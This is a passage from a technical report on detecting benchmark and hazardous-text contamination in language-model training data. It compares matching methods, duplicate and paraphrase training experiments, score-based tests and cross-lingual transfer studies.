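A test looks much less exposed when the search looks only for exact wording. Xu and colleagues graded at most 1.4% of MBPP problems as dirty in any of the web-scale collections they examined, which included the Pile and recent web crawls. Their collections differ from Olmo 3's data, so the 1.4% is not directly comparable with the 100% for Olmo 3, but the gap is mostly due to what each search counts.

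Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, used a stricter definition of contamination. A training problem with the same template as a test problem but different numbers and a different answer did not count, whereas Yang and colleagues had left that question open. Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test maths problems without seeing similarity scores. On datasets held out for the final evaluation, exact matching found 7% of the real overlaps. Adding n-grams and other word-overlap measures raised this to 30%.

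No embedding threshold gave both good coverage and good accuracy. At a similarity of 0.80, the rule found 99% of the overlaps, but only 16% of the pairs it flagged were real, which would mean many false flags across a whole corpus. At 0.95, 82% of the flagged pairs were real, but the rule found only 63% of the overlaps. A rule that used a language model for the doubtful pairs found 98% of the overlaps, and 98% of its flags were correct. So string matching performs poorly even when a shared algorithm does not always count as contamination. Xin's percentages cover only overlaps that the initial search retrieved, and nobody knows how many it missed.

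At least one developer, Nvidia, now screens the data it uses after pretraining this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a screening that retrieves candidates by both n-grams and embeddings, after which a language model labels each pair as a copy, a paraphrase, a leaked answer, a leaked method or harmless. Nvidia tested the screening on more than 10,000 altered questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases, translations and abstract versions. It caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged one of a similar number of harmless texts.

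In the real data, this screening removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the total, but these matched 6.0% of all the benchmark questions, spread over 22 of 30 benchmarks. A verifier who hears that contamination affects only a tiny share of the training data should therefore ask what share of the excluded items it affects. *K2-Horizon* calls contamination rare because the worst-affected source had matches in 0.026% of its documents, which is a share of the training data rather than of the test questions.

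### Training on half of a benchmark

Finding a duplicate does not show that the model learned from it, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested the effect of training on duplicates. They split three benchmarks in half, gave the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 further training on copies or synthetic duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. As a control, they also tested it on a different benchmark in a related field, where scores should improve only if the model has gained a broader skill. As another control, they trained on the non-duplicate texts most similar to the test questions, to find out whether text on the same topic is enough to raise scores.

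| Benchmark and control | Training text | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR; TrueDetective | No further training | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Same clues, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| | Similar text | – | 65.3 to 68.6 | 25.1 to 26.7 |
| ZebraLogic; ARC-Challenge | No further training | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
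| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Paraphrased, reordered and moved to new categories | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP; HumanEval | No further training | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar text | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, copies and duplicates both raised the score by about 20 points, as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones. The model cannot have remembered the culprits in mysteries it never saw, so it must have learned how to solve mysteries of this type. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization because scores improved on new questions from the same benchmark but not on the related benchmark.

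The training text also contained worked reasoning by Claude Opus 4.5, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries. When a weaker model wrote the reasoning, the final scores were about four or five points lower. The 20 points therefore reflect both a duplicate question and a good explanation of how to solve it. A rewritten question without an explanation might have a smaller effect.

The controls for MuSR are weak. Olmo 3 scores close to the 24% expected from guessing on TrueDetective, so that test might not detect a modest improvement in reasoning. The similar texts were not close matches either. The closest text in the corpus to any mystery had a similarity of about 0.4, and a manual review found nothing resembling these puzzles. The comparison is more informative for MBPP, because the corpus contains a lot of closely related code. Training on similar text without duplicates raised the MBPP score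 by only 2.4 points, which is within the margin of error.

On ZebraLogic, by contrast, paraphrased puzzles barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than eight points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the changes to the puzzles and to the reasoning added up until the training text no longer resembled the test. They also caution that Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half the benchmark, so it had seen many of the puzzles counted as unseen.

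On MBPP, duplicates raised the score on the seen half less than exact copies did, but raised the score on the unseen half more. They also raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points, while exact copies did not raise it. A possible reason is that the duplicates included several different working solutions to each exercise, which may have taught the model more about programming in general. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between the two scores on the unseen half could be partly due to chance.

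### Duplicates at a natural rate

These experiments used far more duplicates than a normal training set contains. To estimate a realistic amount, Spiesberger and colleagues sampled from the 0.1% of training texts most similar to an MBPP problem. About 40% of the sampled texts were duplicates, which works out to about 4 in every 10,000 training texts. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second version of the training set contained four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a third contained no mysteries. They trained Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on each version.

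| Model after ten passes | Half of MuSR | No mysteries | Duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

The duplicates raised the score on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points in all three models. The evidence is weaker for Olmo 3, because duplicates had made no difference to its score on unseen mysteries after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without mysteries got worse.

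Subtracting the gain on the unseen half from the gain on the seen half gives a rough measure of what a model learned about the particular mysteries. The difference is 3 to 6 points for duplicates and 23 to 32 points for exact copies. The GSM-8K rewrites in Dekoninck and colleagues' experiment retained a much larger share of the originals' effect. One likely reason is that the MuSR duplicates in these runs changed some of the clues as well as the story. How much a model learns about a text from a rewrite seems to depend heavily on how much of the text's specific detail the rewrite keeps.

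"Natural" also needs some qualification, because the rate comes from beginners' programming exercises, which occur all over the web, while the corpus contained no duplicates of MuSR. Because every mystery in the seen half had its duplicates in the same small dataset, one in twenty training examples was a mystery. The researchers note that duplicates might have a different effect during pretraining, which involves far more data. They also expect duplicates to be more common in the training data of commercial models than in Olmo 3's, because many developers now deliberately produce reworded text in bulk.

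### Comparing scores instead of texts

All of these searches need access to the training data. Dekoninck and colleagues designed ConStat for outsiders who can only ask the model questions. They define contamination as a score higher than the model's performance on comparable questions would predict, regardless of what was in the training data.

A simple comparison of two scores would be misleading if one set of questions is harder. To correct for this, they run about 20 reference models on both sets and fit a curve, H, that converts a score on the comparison set into the expected score on the benchmark. The estimated contamination is

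δ = S(benchmark) − H(S(comparison))

where S is the tested model's score. In their example, a model scores 60% on the comparison questions, and the curve translates this into an expected 37% on the benchmark. The model actually scores 72%, so δ is 35 points. They repeat the calculation on random resamples of the questions and reference models to find out whether a difference of that size could be due to chance.

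The comparison questions determine what the test can find. They can be reworded versions of the benchmark's own questions, new questions of the same kind, or an existing benchmark for the same skill. Comparison with new questions caught 98% of the 61 models the researchers had deliberately contaminated.

Comparing a model's scores on the original and reworded questions is a poor check if the model trained on rewrites, because such a model does as well on another rewording as on the original. All four models that had trained on rewrites of GSM-8K passed this check. For the Llama 2 model whose true gain was 50 points, it gave an estimate of −6.8 points. A comparison with new questions exposed all four models and gave an estimate of 56 points for the Llama 2 model.

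However, new questions reveal a gap only if the gain doesn't extend to them. In the MuSR experiment, the unseen mysteries improved as much as the seen ones, so a comparison with freshly written mysteries would probably have found no gap. Only a different benchmark could have shown that the improvement was narrow. With MBPP, even a different benchmark would have failed to show this, because the HumanEval score rose more than the MBPP score.

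Dekoninck and colleagues could reply that a gain that carries over to other tasks is a real skill, and so is not contamination by their definition. That definition is sensible for ranking models fairly, but it does not help a verifier check whether a developer excluded certain texts, because a model may have gained a broad and lasting ability from those texts.

A gap can also have a cause other than contamination. Phi-2 scored 36 points higher on GSM-8K than expected from its results on MathQA, another mathematics test. The researchers suspect this is because MathQA requires an immediate multiple-choice answer, while GSM-8K lets the model write out its reasoning. The absence of a gap does not prove that the model never saw the questions. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, cites earlier experiments in which models memorized test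 items without answering them any better.

Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers publish a control benchmark next to each test result, and choose one on which the model scores well above chance. This would make narrow gains easier to spot, but the cause of a gain would still be uncertain unless the training data were open to inspection.

### From test questions to hazardous text

String matching also misses reworded hazardous text, because the failure depends on the wording and not the subject. Retrieval with a judge should also work better than a fixed threshold there, but the experiments tested it under favourable conditions, with a complete list of short items to search for. Xin's six mathematics tests, for example, contain 1,949 problems in total.

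A verifier with a list of 1,000 excluded papers would first have to divide them into searchable pieces. If each paper has 10,000 tokens and each piece has 250, that makes 40,000 pieces. Judging 100 candidates for each piece would take 4 million judgements. A large developer or a government could probably afford this, but it is a much bigger job than checking a benchmark. Many of the pieces would also be introductions, acknowledgements and other text that nobody needs to exclude.

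The judge would also need a different criterion for scientific papers. For programming problems, the criterion can be whether solving one is enough to solve the other, but there is no such test for a paper. A training document may contain one of a paper's twenty findings, or explain the method without the results, so someone has to decide how much of the paper's content a document must contain to count as a rewrite.

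The gains on unseen questions probably depend on the type of knowledge. Working through one murder mystery can help a model solve the next, but learning when the Arven bridge opened doesn't help it answer questions about other bridges. The MMLU results are therefore a better guide than the MuSR results for factual knowledge, although few documents in a real training run would appear 16 times. Practical know-how may be more like the skills MuSR tests. If so, rewrites of a few documents could improve a model's performance on tasks that none of them describes, and a search for rewrites of the excluded text would understate their effect.

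Tests based on a model's performance would be harder to apply. A verifier could compare a model's score on hazardous biology with its score on ordinary biology, using other models to establish how the two scores normally relate. But Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge that contaminated reference models make their test less likely to flag anything. If most available models have trained on the same hazardous papers, a model whose developer broke a promise to exclude them would look normal.

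## Translated test questions and facts

A translation can keep the full meaning of a text while sharing almost no strings with it. In Spanish, the bridge sentence might read "El puente de Arven se inauguró en 1931 y lleva trenes sobre el río Sel", which shares only "Arven", "1931" and "Sel" with the English. A Japanese version would normally write the names in Japanese characters too, so only the date would match. How much this matters to a verifier depends on whether a model can use in English what it has read in another language. In three studies, the amount that carried over ranged from about half to almost nothing.

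### Test questions in seven languages

In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used two multilingual models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. They translated three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, MathQA and the science test ARC-Challenge) into seven languages. They then trained separate copies of the models, each on one translated test in one language, with 36 passes through it, and tested each copy on the same questions in English. They trained other copies on the original English questions.

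LLaMA3-8B scored 63.8 on the English MMLU before training on the test questions. Its score rose to 80.6 after training on the Spanish version, to only 66.2 after the Japanese version, and to 98.0 after the English version. Dividing the gain from each translation by the gain from English gives a rough measure of how much carried over.

| Language of the training questions | LLaMA3-8B, English MMLU | Share of the English gain | Qwen1.5-7B, English MMLU | Share of the English gain |
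|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 63.8 | – | 60.1 | – |
| English | 98.0 | 100% | 97.9 | 100% |
| Spanish | 80.6 | 49% | 77.5 | 46% |
| Italian | 79.9 | 47% | 75.0 | 39% |
| French | 79.2 | 45% | 76.1 | 42% |
| German | 65.3 | 4% | 73.2 | 35% |
| Chinese | 71.1 | 21% | 67.9 | 21% |
| Korean | 68.1 | 13% | 62.0 | 5% |
| Japanese | 66.2 | 7% | 62.3 | 6% |

Practice with the style of the test can't explain much of the Spanish gain, because the Japanese questions gave the same practice and added only about two points. But the shares probably overstate the effect of translated questions. A model that scores 98 has little left to gain, so it might have taken far fewer than 36 passes through the English questions to match the gain from 36 passes through the Spanish ones. LLaMA3-8B translated the questions and may have done it worse for some languages than for others, which also complicates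 the comparison.

Language mattered much less on MathQA. Even the Korean questions raised LLaMA3-8B's score from 42.0 to 81.7, 71% of the gain from the English questions. Most answer options in MathQA are numbers, which translation leaves unchanged, so the model had seen the correct answers exactly as they appear in the English test. Results on ARC-Challenge were erratic. Korean questions lowered LLaMA3-8B's score by nearly 15 points, while Chinese questions raised Qwen1.5-7B's by 20, more than any European language did. Yao and colleagues suspect that poor translations were the cause.

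### Increasing doses of Arabic

In *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) gave four open-weight models further training on English MMLU questions from outside the test, and added Arabic versions of none, 10%, 50% or all of the test questions. All four models improved on the English test as the share of translated test questions rose. Between none and all, scores rose from 57.7 to 69.0 for Mistral 7B, from 33.2 to 43.1 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama, from 55.3 to 58.1 for a small Qwen and from 22.0 to 28.4 for a small Gemma.

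These gains are hard to measure. Gemma's scores fall both above and below the 25% expected from guessing. Models that received more Arabic test questions also received more training overall, and the study has no control group trained on an equal number of Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. The study also has no model trained on the English test, so the share of the full effect that the Arabic questions produced is unknown. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage containing the answer, some scores rose and others fell, with Mistral's dropping from 30.2 to 11.4 at full exposure.

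Abbas and colleagues then ran Min-K%++, a membership test based on how confidently a model predicts each token of a text, on the English questions. They report the AUROC, the probability that the test ranks a randomly chosen seen item above a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU the values ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, so the test gave no sign of exposure, even for Mistral, whose score had risen by 11 points. It is unclear why the values fall below 0.5, because the researchers did not run the test on models trained without the Arabic questions.

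### What one foreign exposure is worth

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) found a far smaller effect in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*. They trained bilingual models from scratch, half on English and half on Arabic text, and scattered 2,048 invented facts through the training data, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Short documents stated each fact in varied wording, and the Arabic documents spelled the invented names in Arabic letters.

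The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. Each group had its own combination of exposures, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in English and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in Arabic. A fact in one group might therefore appear 20 times in English and 1,000 times in Arabic. After training, the model answered five multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language, and the researchers fitted a straight-line regression:

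accuracy in A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B + ε

N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in languages A and B, α is the accuracy without any exposure, and ε is the error. The coefficient β_A is the accuracy gained from one exposure in the language of the question, and β_B is the accuracy gained from one exposure in the other language. The cross-language equivalence score is

score = 100 × β_B ÷ β_A

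averaged over both directions. At 100%, reading a fact in the other language is as useful as reading it in the language of the question. At 0%, it is useless.

For English questions in the 360-million-parameter model, β_A was 0.00049 and β_B was 0.0000031. In this linear fit, a thousand English exposures add 49 percentage points of accuracy, and a thousand Arabic exposures add 0.3 points. The ratio is 0.64%, and averaging it with the ratio for the opposite direction gives a score of 0.9%. A 7-billion-parameter English–Arabic model scored 5.9%, and a small English–Russian model scored 1.9%. Dividing 100 by the score gives the number of foreign exposures that equal one native exposure, which is about 111 for the small English–Arabic model and 17 for the large one.

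Those two numbers are less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.9% score runs from −5.5% to 7.4%, so one native exposure could be equivalent to 14 foreign ones, or there could be no transfer at all. The interval also doesn't account for differences between training runs, because the researchers had the budget for only one run per setting.

The straight line also describes learning poorly, because accuracy climbs steeply over the first few hundred exposures and then flattens. Gaber and colleagues therefore tried a logarithmic curve, which fitted better and gave scores of 0.15% for the small model and 0.09% for the large one. At those scores, one native exposure is worth roughly 670 foreign exposures for the small model and 1,100 for the large one. They still prefer the straight line, because the curve's parameters can compensate for one another, which makes its score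 hard to interpret. Both methods put the transfer between English and Arabic close to zero. Only the straight line gives the larger model a higher score, so the apparent improvement from 0.9% to 5.9% is weak evidence that scale solves the problem.

### Two copies of English

Arabic differs from English in script, grammar and much else, so the cause of the low score is unclear. To isolate one possible cause, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English that differed only in their token numbers. A model receives each token as a number and looks up a vector for it, called an embedding. The researchers added 65,536, the size of the vocabulary, to every number in the second copy. If "bridge" is token 500 in the first copy, it is token 66,036 in the second, and the model starts with no indication that the two are the same word.

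The score was −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the large one, which the researchers interpreted as zero. It stayed at zero when both copies of English contained the same documents. The model learned each copy separately, and learning a fact in one did not help it answer questions in the other. Separate vocabularies alone are therefore enough to stop knowledge from transferring between the copies.

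Joining the vocabularies restored the transfer. The score was 82.7% when each pair of matching tokens shared half of its embedding, but only 8.6% when each pair shared a fifth. In another run, the two copies shared the most frequent 2% of tokens, which make up half of all running text, and the score was 59.9%.

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found the same separation in models of up to about a billion parameters, measuring prediction loss instead of using invented facts. They also added translation exercises, which were passages that appeared in one copy and then in the other. With two copies, the models soon translated almost perfectly but became no better at sharing what they had learned. With eight copies, the exercises helped, but a billion-parameter model needed them to make up half of its data. How well a model translates is therefore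 a poor guide to whether it can use a fact across languages.

The vocabulary's share of the English–Arabic gap is less certain. Gaber and colleagues replaced every Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. This raised the small model's score from 0.9% to 12.6%, and doing the same for Russian raised it from 1.9% to 23.3%. When they scrambled the Arabic dictionary so that the words no longer matched in meaning, the score fell to 3.0%, and spelling Arabic in Latin letters gave −0.3%. Shared tokens help only if they mean the same thing in both languages. Most of the gap remained even with a good dictionary, which the researchers attributed to flaws in the word matching and to the remaining grammatical differences.

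### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the two studies disappears when the comparison is limited to languages that don't use the Latin script. Gaber and colleagues paired English only with Arabic and Russian. In Yao's experiment, Japanese produced 6–7% of the English gain, close to the 5.9% equivalence score for Arabic in the larger of Gaber's models. Yao's figure is a share of a test-score gain and Gaber's is a rate of exchange between exposures, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both are small. The large effects in Yao's data come from Spanish, Italian and French, and nobody has measured the equivalence score for those languages.

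Script also predicts transfer in larger and newer models. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five reasoning models on local knowledge from around the world. After they controlled for question difficulty and how well each model reads each language, a model was 12 to 13 percentage points more likely to answer correctly if the question was in the same script as the language the knowledge came from. Sharing a language family made no significant difference.

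This is a correlation, and translators may make more mistakes with names when they change scripts. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore gave three of the models the main name in its original language. That raised accuracy by 2.1 points on questions that crossed scripts and by 0.5 points on the others, so unrecognised names explain part of the problem, though apparently a small part.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, using saved checkpoints of the open model OLMo-7B. In languages not written in the Latin alphabet, how often a fact appeared in the training data predicted fairly well whether the model knew it. It predicted less well in French, Spanish, Catalan and Turkish, because the model also knew many facts that were rare in those languages and had probably learned them from English. This transfer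 was limited and mostly involved facts about named people and places. Names are the words most likely to be spelled alike in languages that share an alphabet, as with "Arven" and "Sel" in the Spanish sentence.

Script does not explain every result in Yao's table. German uses the Latin alphabet and is closely related to English, yet training on German translations raised LLaMA3-8B's scores less than training on Japanese ones did. That could be chance, since each language had only one training run and the translations were made by machine. German also had a much larger effect on Qwen1.5-7B.

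Another difference is that Yao's and Abbas's models had been trained on several languages before the experiment, while Gaber's learned the languages and the facts at the same time. A model that already connects "puente" with "bridge" should be better able to use a Spanish fact in English. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate case. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and taught it Persian from text without any sentence that named the subjects of 500 test facts.

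On Persian questions with five plausible options, the filtered model got 32.4% right. A version trained on the complete Persian text got 46.6%, and the original English model, which had never been trained on Persian, got 26.0%. The filtered model answered correctly in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it could recall in English and 24.4% of those it could not. This suggests that some knowledge transferred from English to Persian, mainly about subjects that were very common in the English data. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model scored barely above the baseline, and an excluded technical paper is likely to be about a rare subject.

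Oji and colleagues also tried removing only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer. Accuracy fell to 40.0%, a drop less than half as large as the one from removing every mention of the subject. They suspect that the model pieced the facts together from neighbouring sentences. An exclusion rule that covers only explicit statements of a fact could fail in the same way, even without translation.

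Knowing both languages beforehand does not ensure that a model can use what it learns in one equally well in the other. In *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) further trained multilingual models on English text about Harry Potter and about 200 invented authors. The models translated well between English and other European languages, but they answered questions about the new material best in English. Yao's results also suggest this, since a single multilingual model gained seven times as much from Spanish as from Japanese.

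Another difference is that Yao's models were trained on the same test questions repeatedly at the very end of training, while Gaber's were trained on each fact at scattered points throughout. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) show in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* that timing can matter. They inserted translation test items into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Items inserted early raised the score sharply, but the gain faded as training went on, and items inserted late had a larger final effect. The researchers warn that experiments that use further training may therefore exaggerate the effect of contamination.

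But this does not explain Gaber's low score. Kocyigit and colleagues found the largest final effect when they scattered the items evenly, much as Gaber and colleagues did. Gaber's models also learned well from scattered exposures in the language of the question, so scattering could explain the low score only if it harmed just the transfer between languages. Repetition does not explain the score either, because Gaber's most frequent facts appeared 1,000 times and Yao's questions only 36.

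On this evidence, differences in script and vocabulary explain more of the disagreement than the other two candidates. Whether a model already knows both languages may well matter too, but no experiment has varied that alone.

### An experiment that would decide

The missing experiment would train a current multilingual model on Gaber's invented facts, using Arabic and Spanish, the same numbers of exposures and the same score. Some facts would appear in one block at the end of training and others at scattered points. Training another model from scratch on English and Spanish would complete the comparison.

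If the multilingual model scored far above 6% for Arabic, prior knowledge of both languages would be the main reason for the difference between the studies. If Arabic stayed near 6% and Spanish scored far higher in both models, the languages themselves would be the reason. A large gap between the facts in the block and the scattered ones would point to timing. Researchers could then use Serbian to separate the effect of script from other differences between languages, because its speakers write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. They could teach the same facts in the same Serbian sentences, half in each script, and ask about them in English.

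Chua's work with invented authors comes closest to this design. But it compares how well models answer in each language, which also depends on how well they write that language, so it does not measure the value of a single exposure.

### Swapping the wrong options

Yao and colleagues proposed a way to check for exposure that does not depend on the wording of the training text. They keep each question and its correct answer, but replace the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the same test, and shuffle the order. For example, if a question about the year the Arven bridge opened offers 1928, 1931, 1934 and 1940, the altered version might offer 1931, "granite", "the liver" and "Queen Ilse". The altered question is much easier, since only one option is a year. But a model that has memorized the correct answers, and makes little use of the questions, may choose badly because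 all four options are correct answers to some question in the test.

The untouched LLaMA3-8B improved by 26 points on the altered MMLU, while every version trained on translations got worse, by between 9 and 43 points. The untouched Qwen1.5-7B gained 17 points, while the versions trained on translations ranged from a loss of 7 to a gain of 4. Three earlier detection methods had missed nearly all of the models trained on translations. One of them, which checks whether a model can reproduce the answer options word for word, gave those models a lower reading than the untouched ones.

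On ARC-Challenge, the test missed the LLaMA3-8B trained on the German questions, which improved by 13.8 points against 12.7 for the untouched model. That miss is not very troubling, because the German questions had raised the model's original score by only 0.3 points. On MathQA, the untouched LLaMA3-8B gained 13.6 points and the exposed versions gained between 1 and 6. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because several exposed versions already scored above 90 and could not have gained 13.6 points.

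Heavy training may also have exaggerated the effect. After 36 passes through the German MMLU, LLaMA3-8B scored 29.5% on the easier version, barely better than guessing and down from 90.1% before that training. The model had lost a general ability as well as memorized some answers. A model trained on the translated questions only a few times, among billions of other texts, would probably show a much smaller difference.

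In practice, a verifier also has no untouched copy of the model to compare with. Yao and colleagues tried the test on 12 public models and compared them with one another. They flagged Microsoft's Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points. But its scores were 23.8 and 25.0, about what guessing gives on a test with four options. A model that could not handle the question format would produce the same result, so the small gain is weak evidence of contamination.

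The method does not extend well to excluded papers either. It works because the model was trained on a list of questions with their correct answers. A model that learned about the Arven bridge from a Spanish article was not trained on such a list, so the altered question should be easier for it, just as it would be for an unexposed model.

### Consistency across languages

Abbas and colleagues suggest asking a model each test question in English, Arabic and French, with the options shuffled, and counting how often it gives the same answer in all three. They expect a model that has memorized the content of a question to be unusually consistent. If a model guessed independently each time, the second and third answers would each have a one in four chance of matching the first, so all three would agree on 6.25% of the questions.

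| Model | No Arabic test questions | 10% | 50% | 100% | Change in English MMLU, 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.6% | 38.0% | 52.6% | 34.5% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.0% | 57.4% | 79.9% | 49.0% | +2.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27.4% | 42.6% | 72.3% | 85.1% | +6.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 28.3% | 31.0% | 30.5% | +11.3 |

Consistency rose in every model, but not in proportion to the effect it is meant to detect. Mistral gained the most on the English test and changed the least in consistency. Llama and Qwen were less consistent at full exposure than at half. Qwen's starting value is also unreliable, since its standard deviation over three runs was 11.7 points.

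Gemma's result suggests another explanation. At full exposure it gave the same answer in all three languages 85% of the time, yet it got only 28% of the English questions right, so most of the matching answers must have been wrong. A model that always chose option B would give the same answer in every language and score about 25%. Further training on multiple-choice questions could easily produce this kind of habit without the model memorizing particular questions. The measure does not separate agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones, and Abbas and colleagues recommend that future work do so.

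They call the method a diagnostic and say it does not prove that a text was in the training data. Random guessing is also a weak baseline. A capable model gives the answers it knows in any language it reads well, so high consistency is normal for a good multilingual model. The only informative comparison would be with a version of the same model that was not trained on the text, which a verifier rarely has.

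### Asking in the other language

Translations are easier to detect when the verifier can read the declared data. A judge that reads both languages can compare a Spanish document with an English one, if the initial search retrieves the pair. An embedding model that handles only English well could miss the pair, so the verifier has to check that the search works for every language in the data.

Gaber's low scores suggest that knowledge tests can miss excluded text when only the finished model is available. A score near zero means that the model fails to answer English questions about facts from its Arabic training data. It may still answer them in Arabic, because the same experiments show that models learn a fact well in the language of the training text. If a developer trained on an Arabic version of an excluded paper, an English test might not detect it, while anyone could get the information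 by asking in Arabic and translating the answer. A verifier should therefore ask its questions in every language that makes up a substantial part of the training data, and spell names as writers of that language would.

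## Invented facts taught through several wordings

A same-language paraphrase shares most of its vocabulary and all of its names with the original, so the barrier between English and Arabic does not apply to it. Within one language, Gaber and colleagues' models learned invented facts well from 200 to 300 varied documents per subject, with no standard version among them. Other experiments compare training on varied texts with training on copies of a single text, which shows how much a model loses or gains when it gets only the rewrites.

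### Copies and paraphrases during pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, continued pretraining OLMo checkpoints with 120 extra passages. GPT-4 wrote the passages about fictional things, such as a government of Mars led by a politician called Zorgon. Training included 40 of the passages ten times each as exact copies, another 40 ten times each as paraphrases, and the last 40 only once. The exposures were 100 training steps apart, and training then continued for another 1,500 steps on ordinary data.

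For each passage, the researchers wrote 15 sentences and measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending. The sentences tested three levels of recall:

- **Exact recall:** five sentences came straight from the passage.
- **Recall in new words:** five were paraphrases of those sentences with the same ending.
- **Combination:** five required the model to put together facts from different parts of the passage. One asked for the name of the agreement that came out of diplomacy with Jupiter's moons, when the passage mentions the moons and the agreement in separate sentences.

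Some of the combination sentences are easier than this description suggests. One requires knowing what digital project the government launched, which the passage states almost outright.

The probability of the right ending jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next one. The jumps were largest for exact recall and smallest for combination. Copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases at all three levels, even on the reworded sentences. But the model forgot faster after copies, and by step 2,000 the probabilities were about the same for both groups of passages. With paraphrases, the model recalled the content almost as well in new words as in the original wording.

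Ten paraphrases therefore taught roughly as much lasting content as ten copies. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the researchers generated only nine paraphrases of each passage, so the tenth exposure must have been either the original or a repeat.

### How fast the knowledge fades

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the gain was left t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

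R(t) = (ℓ(t) − ℓ(before)) ÷ (ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before))

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the correct ending. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model has lost everything it gained. R fell by a roughly constant amount, a, each time t grew tenfold. If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of its peak gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. The table gives a for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. A higher number means faster forgetting.

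| Tokens seen before the experiment | Level of recall | After copies | After paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 billion | Exact | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| | New words | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| | Combination | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 500 billion | Exact | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| | New words | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| | Combination | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 trillion | Exact | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| | New words | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| | Combination | 0.16 | 0.19 |

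Between steps 10 and 1,000, the model's earliest checkpoint lost 48% of its peak gain in recall of reworded facts after seeing copies, and 40% after seeing paraphrases. Chang and colleagues conclude that repeated copies make generalizable knowledge fade faster, and suggest that this helps explain why removing duplicates from training data improves models.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. At the latest checkpoint, the advantage of paraphrases disappears for reworded recall and reverses for combination. The 1-billion-parameter model, tested after 494 billion tokens, forgot paraphrased content faster than copied content (0.26 against 0.22 for reworded recall). When the researchers cut the batch size (the number of text sequences per training step) from 2,048 to 128, neither kind of exposure had a consistent advantage. Facts learned from paraphrases probably last about as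 long as facts learned from copies, and sometimes longer.

Forgetting also limits what a model can learn from a single rewrite. Extending the fitted lines to zero suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model would lose its whole gain in reworded recall after roughly 70 to 300 billion further tokens. If a fact appeared less often than that, the gains would never accumulate. In a training run of 15 trillion tokens, a fact would therefore need something like 50 to 200 evenly spaced appearances. This estimate is very rough because the measurements covered only about 6 billion tokens of forgetting, and larger models may behave differently. Still, a model probably learns little from one paraphrase early in a long run, but could learn a lot from a synthetic dataset with hundreds of versions of the same document.

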